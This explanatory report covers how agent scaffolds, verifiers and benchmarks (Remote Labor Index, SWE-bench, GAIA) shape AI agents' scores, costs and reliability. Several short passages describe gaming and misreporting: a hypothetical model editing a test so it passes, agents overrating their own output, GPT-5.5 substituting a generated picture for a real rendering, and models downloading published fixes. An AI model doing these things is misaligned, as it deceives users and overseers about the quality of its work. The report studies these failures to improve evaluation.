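# Scaffolding and workflows that turn AI model capability into real-world outcomes

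## What surrounds a model when it does real work

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and in most recent versions images, and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or send an email on its own. Other software has to read the model's output, carry out the actions it specifies and return the results to the model. Engineers call this software a scaffold, and many researchers call it a "harness". A model and its scaffold together form an agent. The agent is part of a workflow, which includes every step from choosing a task to using the result, and people do many of these steps.

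The idea of an agent is older than language models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a system that perceives an environment, keeps track of where its task stands, reasons about what to do next, acts, and adapts to the feedback. A single question to a chatbot does not meet this definition, and neither does a fixed script that runs the same commands whatever happens, because an agent's next step depends on the result of the last one.

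### The agent loop

In an invented example of the cycle, a programmer's function for averaging a list of numbers fails a test (a short program that checks the function). The programmer asks an agent to fix it.

1. The scaffold sends the model a text with the programmer's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools: read a file, change a file, run the tests.
2. The model replies with a request to read the function and the test. The scaffold opens both files and adds their contents to the text.
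3. The function divides the sum of the list by its length, and the test hands it an empty list, so the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. The model proposes an edit: for an empty list, return the special value "None". The scaffold writes the change to the file.
4. The model asks for a test run. The scaffold runs the test and returns the output. The test has failed again, with a message that it expected 0 and received None.
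5. The model takes the error message into account, proposes a second edit that returns 0, and asks for another run.
6. The test passes. The model writes a closing message that contains no further request, and the scaffold stops the loop.

The model only wrote short pieces of text here. It kept no memory between them, as the scaffold usually resends the whole history at every turn. The failed run in step 4 kept the agent from handing over its first edit as finished work.

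The test in this example is the verifier, which determines whether a result is right, and the agent can only be as trustworthy as its verifier. If the model had changed the test to expect None, the run would also have passed. A scaffold can prevent this by making the test files read-only, but someone has to anticipate the problem.

### What a scaffold supplies

Guo and colleagues divide a scaffold into six parts. An observation interface determines what the model sees, and an action interface determines what it can do. A context manager selects the text for each turn, a control loop runs the cycle, a store keeps files and the state of the task, and a final layer handles checking and permissions. Working engineers tend to use plainer names for much the same things, such as instructions, tools and a place to run code.

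One example is the set-up in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 report by the Center for AI Safety on how well agents do freelance projects. The Center, a research non-profit, ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the scaffolds those companies offer to programmers. It added a tool that lets the model look at a screenshot, click or type, and look again. Each agent worked in a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound, and had a powerful graphics processor for heavy jobs such as rendering.

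Long tasks are also limited by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Hours of work produce far more text than one window holds, so the scaffold has to shorten, summarise or drop old material, and the model can no longer use whatever is dropped. Memory between sessions partly solves this by giving the model files for notes that it can reopen later.

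Subagents are another remedy. The main agent starts a separate run of a model, gives it one part of the job and gets back only the result, which keeps the intermediate work out of the main agent's context window. Anthropic reports on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

An agent also needs a rule for when to stop. The agent in the invented example stopped when the model made no further request, which relies on the model's own judgement of its work. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were "overly optimistic about their own output", so it added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief. The working agent revises until the critic approves the work or the project reaches its limit of 24 hours or $50 ($150 for Claude Fable 5, whose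 tokens cost more).

### Errors that compound, and queues

Two short calculations, both invented illustrations, show why checking and staffing can matter as much as the quality of the model.

Suppose a task takes twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If any uncaught error spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or 36%. A check that catches every failed step and allows one retry, also with a 95% chance of success, reduces the failure rate per step to one in 400 and raises the chance of completing the task to 95%. With a weaker check that catches only half of the errors, the chance is 59%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is optimistic because an agent that has misunderstood the brief will probably misunderstand it again on the retry.

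For the other calculation, suppose a pipeline of agents produces 1,000 suspected software flaws a week and reviewers can examine 100. They can confirm at most 100 flaws a week. A model that doubles the output to 2,000 doesn't raise that limit, and the backlog grows by 1,900 a week instead of 900. If only one finding in four is real, the reviewers confirm about 25 a week. If a filter before review raises that share to three in four, they confirm about 75 without working any faster. Queues like this now limit how quickly people fix the security flaws that AI finds.

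### Capability, score, acceptance and effect

Reports of AI progress often conflate four things that these calculations treat separately. Capability is what a model could do in the best possible setup. A score is what it achieved in one scaffold on one set of tasks. Acceptance is which outputs the people or programs in a workflow approve. The effect is what changes in the world afterwards, such as a flaw being removed or a patient getting the right treatment.

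*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) allows a fairly close look at the gaps between them. It contains 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include product designs, architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200; a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

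An agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the complete project. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Two evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, which is high for judgements of this kind, partly because nearly all the work was plainly inadequate. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

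In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were obvious to anyone who opened the files. Evaluators marked 36% of the deliverables as incomplete and 18% as corrupted, and one typical fault was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents that could not check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

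Thirteen months later, the top figure was 41.3%, from a model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 and announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Results published | Model or agent | Scaffold | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Screen, mouse and keyboard | 0.8% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Command line | 1.7% | Mazeika and colleagues |
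| October 2025 | Manus | The product's own | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI with screen control and critic | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with screen control and critic | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with screen control and critic | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Not in Anthropic's table | 17.9% | Anthropic |
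| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not in Anthropic's table | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not in Anthropic's table | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not in Anthropic's table | 41.3% | Anthropic |

In the two GPT-5 rows, the same model's rate doubled when it worked through typed commands instead of a screen and mouse. The difference is roughly two projects out of 240, so it is weak evidence about which scaffold is better. But it does show that "GPT-5's score" is an incomplete description because the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model's capability.

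The same caution applies to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% between October 2025 and July 2026. The models improved over that period, but the evaluators also changed the scaffold, added the critic and set new limits on time and money. The Center for AI Safety did not report running any older model in the new set-up, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the rise came from the models. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is easier to attribute to the model, if Anthropic tested both in the same scaffold.

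Acceptance rates depend on who is judging. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33%. A business that relied on it would have sent out a lot of work that clients would refuse. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a true rendering of its own malformed 3D model. To catch the substitution, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and current agents are weak at operating such software. The judge is still useful for comparing models, because it ranked them in nearly the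 right order.

Partial credit can mislead in a similar way. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available points. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A model that earns two thirds of the points has done much less than two thirds of the job, because someone still has to find what is missing and supply it.

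The Remote Labor Index does not measure the effect of the agents' work. The original clients had their finished projects long before any agent started, and no one used what the agents made. The evaluators also had a professional's version to compare with the agents' work, which a real client would not have. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, so even a rate of 100% would leave part of remote work untested. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite an older example from medicine of the gap between test results and outcomes. A tool for predicting sepsis did well when its developer validated it and far worse in hospitals.

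The Center for AI Safety found in the index that agents don't fail more often on projects that take people longer. The twenty-step calculation would predict that they do, if errors simply compounded. Agents can finish some digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. The time a project takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent, and the kind of work evidently matters more than its length.

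### What people disagree about

Some people who build and study agents expect better models to make scaffolds unnecessary, and results on one test support this view. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate helper scaffold to play Pokémon, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. Developers also increasingly train models in planning, tool use and error recovery, skills that scaffolds used to supply.

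Guo and colleagues describe this migration and still conclude that it changes the scaffold's role rather than eliminating it. The Fable 5 announcement also supports this conclusion. When Anthropic gave its models a file for notes while they played the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as the weaker Opus 4.8's. The notes were a resource that the stronger model used better, whereas maps for Pokémon made up for poor vision and became redundant when vision improved. Training can't give a model permission to change a file or a budget to spend, so some scaffold will remain. It is still unclear how much its design will affect results. To find out, researchers have to hold the model fixed, vary the scaffold, and see whether the difference in results shrinks with each new generation of models.

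Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on what happens after an agent has finished its work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. The paper opposes what it calls technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and attributes this belief to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress within a few years. It is just as critical of people who point out the obstacle without asking whether drug testing itself could become faster.

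Scaffolds will fade and organisations will still set the pace can both be true, because scaffolds mostly affect the score, while organisations mostly affect whether the work is accepted and what effect it has. The harder challenge to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI might take over checking work as well as producing it, which would shrink the reviewers' backlog. How plausible that is depends on the work. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

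## Coding benchmarks with the model held fixed

Researchers have held a model fixed and varied its scaffold more often in programming than in any other field. Software projects come with tests, which provide a ready-made verifier that takes almost no effort to run. The best-known tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source software. The agent receives the project as it stood before the repair, along with a user's description of the problem, and has to change the code. The changed code must pass hidden tests that failed before the original repair, without breaking others that already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

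Guo and colleagues collected scores on SWE-bench Verified by model and scaffold. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, a gap of 20 percentage points. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, or up to 80.9% if an entry in a vendor's scaffold is included. These figures are weak evidence that scaffolds mattered less as models improved. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 are different models, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months apart, so some of each gap may come from the model.

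### What a fair comparison needs

In a paired comparison, the same model attempts the same tasks in two scaffolds, and the researcher compares the outcomes task by task. Only tasks that one scaffold solves and the other fails help show which scaffold is better, and there are often few of them.

Chance makes a scaffold's effect harder to measure. A model chooses its words partly at random, so an unchanged agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The 2.4-point gain that the Chinese company Zhipu AI advertised for its own scaffold in August 2026 may therefore have been due to chance. Liu and Han's remedy is to rerun each set-up unchanged and check whether switching scaffolds changes the results more than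 the rerun did.

The number of tasks also matters. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han found that two runs disagree on about six. If two scaffolds are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, and all six favor the same scaffold with probability 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. A split of five to one or wider, which gives a lead of at least four tasks, happens 22% of the time. So a lead of four tasks out of 45, or almost 9 points, is weak evidence on its own that one scaffold is better.

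The two set-ups also have to match in everything except the scaffold, including internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub, and the researchers discarded those runs. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that, for some tasks, the repair was still in the project's stored history of changes. After they removed it, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower.

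The computing resources available to each task can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as compiling software or fitting a statistical model. The company's engineers kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only the memory and processor capacity for each task, in six steps from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

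Extra capacity, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway, and the score barely moved. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. On one task, some models started by installing many data-science packages, which under the strict limit used up the memory before they had written any code. Models that worked out the mathematics from scratch managed within the limit. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their computing setups.

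### Small differences in what agents solve

Liu and Han of Shandong University ran seven models in three scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, the command line. It doesn't shorten the history, so an attempt ends when the context window is full. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with lengthy standing instructions and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and they automatically condense old material. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted 447 others.

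No scaffold was best overall. On the hardest tasks, each of the three scaffolds came first with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied on the remaining model. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2 (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data). Results for single models are less precise, but eight of the twelve comparisons rule out a difference of more than 5 points. On the hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same setup, while switching models changed 26%.

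Reruns were useful with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because the gap between scaffolds changed from run to run. In the first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap by the usual test. A team that had done only the second run would have concluded that one scaffold was better.

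Two exceptions look too large to be due to chance. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, OpenCode's solve rate on the 447 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds'. This is probably because the model sometimes writes a reply so long that it hits a length limit. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode's solve rate on the hardest tasks was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's. *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reported on an earlier version of the study, which covered only five models and found one clear effect, OpenCode's lower solve rate with Qwen3.8-27B. Liu and Han later added two models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a verdict on OpenCode would have depended on when they stopped adding models.

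Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common belief that a model works best in its own vendor's scaffold. Public benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data, so Arjmandi used 80 private tasks, 61 from company code and 19 from programming contests held after the models' training ended. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, a neutral scaffold, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9). The experiment found no advantage for the vendors' scaffolds, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an advantage of several points.

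The average for Opus combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 points worse on the 61 company code tasks and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems, which averages to about −1.2 points across all 80. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data and treats it as a pattern to test again. If it holds up, the average would mislead a team that writes one kind of software.

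Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. They often did so because the hidden tests required behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. They then ran three open-weight models (which anyone can download) in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks.

| Share of tasks solved | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
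|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| Average of the three models | 94.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% |

Dan and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation between passes and failures each factor accounts for. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest is variation between individual attempts.

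The scaffold matters more than the 0.3% suggests. Whether a single attempt succeeds depends mainly on task difficulty and luck, but these largely cancel out when every scaffold is given the same 642 tasks, while the scaffold's effect remains. The averages in the bottom row differ by up to 3 points, mostly because Inkling did badly in Pi. The model's 2.7% likewise understates its effect, which is visible in the gap between Inkling and the other two models.

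### The cost of a solved task

Scaffolds differ much more in cost. The most useful measure is cost per solved task, which is the money spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. This equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap Chinese model, twice on the 45 hardest tasks in each scaffold, for 90 attempts per scaffold. In Claude Code, an attempt cost 1.95 yuan on average and 41 succeeded, so a solved task cost 90 × 1.95 / 41 = 4.28 yuan. In OpenCode, an attempt cost 0.54 yuan and 36 succeeded, so a solved task cost about 1.35 yuan. Claude Code was three times as expensive per solved task, and its five extra successes could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

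Much of the difference comes from text that the scaffold resends at every step. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But a scaffold with short instructions can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps, because the history grows with each step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 141 steps per attempt in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

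Dan and colleagues also found that the scaffold's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, whereas GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. Dickson also describes HarnessTax, a University of California, Berkeley study of seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. It similarly found that pass rates differed by a few points across scaffolds, while costs differed much more.

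In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and chance could account for most of that. But with Qwen, a solved task took about 28,000 tokens in the Goose scaffold and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about forty times as many.

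That ratio is probably inflated. Goose's reported total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, but Mini-SWE-agent's very short instructions alone take 800, and Goose also loads a listing of the project's files, so its total may leave out much of the text it resends. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible contributor but maintain that the ratio is robust. Forty times the tokens also wouldn't mean forty times the bill, because vendors discount text that the model has recently processed. According to Liu and Han, GLM-5.3-Flash's vendor charges 29% of the full price for such text, and DeepSeek charges only 3%.

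Arjmandi made and corrected an accounting error of this kind. Some scaffolds include the resent text in their input totals, and others list it separately. The software treated them all alike, which overstated the neutral scaffold's costs, in some conditions by a factor of five to eight. In the corrected version, the neutral scaffold costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. The comparison with Anthropic's scaffold is still uncertain because 58 runs have no usage record. Depending on which scaffold those runs belong to, the ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3.

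### When the scaffold matters a great deal

Other experiments found effects many times larger. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of connecting OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to SWE-bench tasks, with the same model (GLM 5.1) in both. In the bare version, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a strictly formatted list of lines to remove and add. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable, and 69% of the patches could not be applied to the project. The agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. In the full version, the model edited the files directly and the scaffold generated the patch from the edited files. The agent then solved 71.2%. The model was capable of most of these repairs in the bare version too, but many never reached the verifier because the patches could not be applied.

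Zheng and colleagues then tested seven general-purpose scaffolds with three models on 350 tasks, three times each. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model, the best scaffold solved 62.8% and the worst 38.5%, a gap of 24.3 points. The gap was about 10 points with the other two models. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

Much of the gap between scaffolds, however, is due to GenericAgent, which its developers built to save tokens and which came last with every model. Without it and a variant derived from it, the gap shrinks to 10.3 points with Qwen and to about 5 with the other models. GenericAgent was also by far the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 250 tasks for $12, while the best scaffold, Hermes Agent, solved 286 for $36. That is about 5 cents per task for the first 250 and about 67 cents for each of the additional 36. Whether Hermes Agent is worth the extra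 money depends on how much the buyer values a solved task.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two configurations of one scaffold, with the model limited to a context window of only 20,480 tokens. Claude Code's standing instructions alone would fill four fifths of that. The plain configuration kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The other began shortening old tool results once the text reached half the window, but always kept the latest four complete. It also warned the model when it repeated a failing command and caught a few predictable mistakes in commands.

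Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model that can run on a single powerful computer, solved 43 of 169 tasks in the plain configuration and 72 in the second. Lewis ran each configuration only once, but 34 tasks were solved only in the second configuration and 5 only in the plain one. Three other small models also improved, one from 22 tasks to 53. The second configuration used twice as many tokens in total and about 28% more per solved task, so part of the gain came from working longer.

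Then Lewis gave Qwen a context window of 262,144 tokens, and the advantage disappeared: Qwen solved 102 tasks in the plain configuration and 101 with context management. A large window helped more than careful management of a small one. Most current models have large windows, so they don't need context management for tasks of this length. But the problem would return in a job that runs for days, because it would fill any window.

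More elaborate scaffolds can also make results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on chains of 20 successive requests on the same project, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The researchers ran four models in mini-SWE-agent and in three scaffolds with richer tools. Seven of the twelve comparisons showed no clear difference, and the richer scaffold did worse in the other five. Three of those five involved GLM-5.3-Flash, whose share of completed chains was up to 29 percentage points lower in the richer scaffolds. It also broke existing features more often in them, with a regression rate of 36% to 62%, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent.

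The large and small effects are compatible if a scaffold matters mainly when it hinders the model, for example by requiring an output format the model can't produce reliably, filling the context window, cutting a reply short, or offering more tools than a weak model can handle. The scaffolds in the studies with small differences are mostly mature products, and all of them let the model read and change files, run the tests and see the error messages. Once a scaffold does that, further features seem to add little on tasks like these. Liu and Han cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified in which capable models did just as well with only the command line, and at lower cost.

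*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison across general command-line work and professional tasks, suggests that feedback is the part of a scaffold that matters. Models start almost all repairs of their own errors, so the outcome often depends on whether the scaffold reports a failure in a form the model can use. A model that makes more errors has more to gain from a scaffold that catches them.

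### Stronger and weaker models

If obstacles explain the large effects, strong models should be less sensitive to the scaffold, because they can get around more obstacles. Ramp, a financial software company, published data on a range of models run both in their native scaffolds and in a generic one that offers only the command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) plots the difference for 13 models against their scores on a general index of model intelligence.

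| Model | Intelligence index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

These are the three largest and the three smallest losses. Across all 13 models, intelligence accounts for about 30% of the variation in how much a model loses. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a link at least this strong would turn up about one time in twenty if there were no real relationship (p = 0.051).

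Capability alone doesn't explain the losses. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other less than one. Two of the three models that lost the most come from OpenAI, possibly because OpenAI trains its models closely on its own scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, far more than models without that training. If that explanation is right, the gap measures how specialised a model is as well as how capable it is.

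A ceiling effect may explain why the scaffold mattered little on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold and had little room to improve. It doesn't explain Ramp's data, in which Claude Fable 5.2 failed more than a quarter of the tasks in both setups, or Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of those tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. That left seven to nine tasks unsolved, yet there was no detectable difference between the three scaffolds.

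The evidence therefore suggests that strong coding models depend less on which competent scaffold they use. Even when Liu and Han removed the command line, a basic tool that agents normally use to run tests, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. But the evidence comes from only a handful of strong models, and it provides little information about the effect of adding independent checks to an agent that already works.

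### Paying for reliability

Naresh Jain tested such an addition in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), an article on software engineer Martin Fowler's website. Jain's "behavioral harness" is an extra layer around a coding agent, consisting of precise specifications of how the finished program must behave, with worked examples of what should happen when something fails, and instructions for checking the program against them. The figures below come from *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an account of his results by an AI agent called Foma.

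The task was to build a service that accepts requests from customers and passes them to an order system. The brief set many rules for handling failures. For example, if the order system takes too long to create an order, the service must reply that it has accepted the request and supply a link for checking progress, instead of reporting an error. Jain ran each condition ten times, starting every attempt from a clean machine. A separate program then applied 178 acceptance tests that the agents had never seen. Separate tests matter because an agent that misreads the brief will build the same mistake into its own tests.

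| Model | Extra layer | Accepted runs | Cost per attempt | Cost per accepted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | $0.406 | $0.406 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | $2.679 | $2.679 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | Not given | 3.3 times the cost of an attempt |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | $0.273 | $0.273 |

GPT-6 Sol, the stronger of the two OpenAI models, passed every test in every run without the extra layer. With the layer, it got the same result but used about 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost 6.6 times as much. The layer raised the number of accepted runs for Luna, the cheaper model, from three to ten. Luna's cost per accepted run with the layer was a third lower than Sol's without it.

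Luna's seven failed programs came close, each passing at least 144 of the 178 tests. The faults were in how the service interacted with other systems. One program reported an error where the brief called for the progress link, and another looked for a password under a slightly different name from the one supplied. A customer who briefly tried one of these programs might well have accepted it.

Foma gives no cost for Luna without the layer, but a break-even cost can be calculated from the table. At three successes in ten, a buyer needs 3.3 attempts on average to get one good program. Going without the layer would therefore be cheaper only if each attempt cost less than 0.3 × $0.273, or about 8 cents. The buyer would also need the 178 tests to identify the good attempts.

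Ten runs per condition are enough to show that the layer helped Luna. If it had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures occurring in the runs without it would have been only about 0.2%. But succeeding in all ten runs with the layer doesn't establish near-perfect reliability, because a system with a true success rate of 75% would do the same about one time in 18.

The experiment covers one new service with an unusually detailed brief, and both models ran at low reasoning effort. Jain also introduced the specifications and the checking together, so it is unclear how much of Luna's improvement came from clearer information and how much from catching errors. For models like Sol, he recommends dropping the continuous checks and running the acceptance tests once at the end, but he has not yet measured this setup.

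The prices cover only the use of the models, not the time needed to write the specifications and checks. Luna with the layer saves 13 cents per run compared with Sol alone, so a team paying an engineer $100 an hour would need about 750 runs to recover one hour of the engineer's time.

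## GAIA and ARC-AGI-3: when the scaffold moves the score by 28 or 36 points

Strong coding models solve about as many tasks in one competent scaffold as in another, but in 2026 the scaffold made a much larger difference on two tests of other kinds of work. On GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, one model's accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, another model's score rose by 36 points when the evaluators changed what it could remember from one move to the next.

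### Three scaffolds on the same questions

GAIA contains 466 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine several steps. In an invented example, the question comes with a spreadsheet of library loans and asks how much loans per resident changed between two censuses. The agent has to open the spreadsheet, find two population figures online and do the arithmetic. A program then grades the final answer.

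*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each. Starace pre-registered the study, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

ReAct, the simplest scaffold, is the plain agent loop, with no separate planning or review. On the library question, it might open the spreadsheet before deciding what to search for. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles. The planner breaks the question into parts, the actor works through them with tools, and the rater reviews the progress and accepts it or asks for a revision. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then starts from a fresh prompt containing the plan and carries it out.

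The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. The first two columns of figures leave out attempts that a software fault cut short, and the last column counts them as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, interrupted attempts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
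| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The 28 points are the difference between Opus's 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater and its 56% in ReAct. Some attempts failed because Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that the company's software library couldn't process. This mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds, and only 82% of Opus's Level 2 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater finished. Counting the unfinished attempts as wrong lowers the scaffold's score because of a bug unrelated to its design. But leaving them out may inflate its score, because questions that depend on hard-to-reach web pages could be harder than average. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

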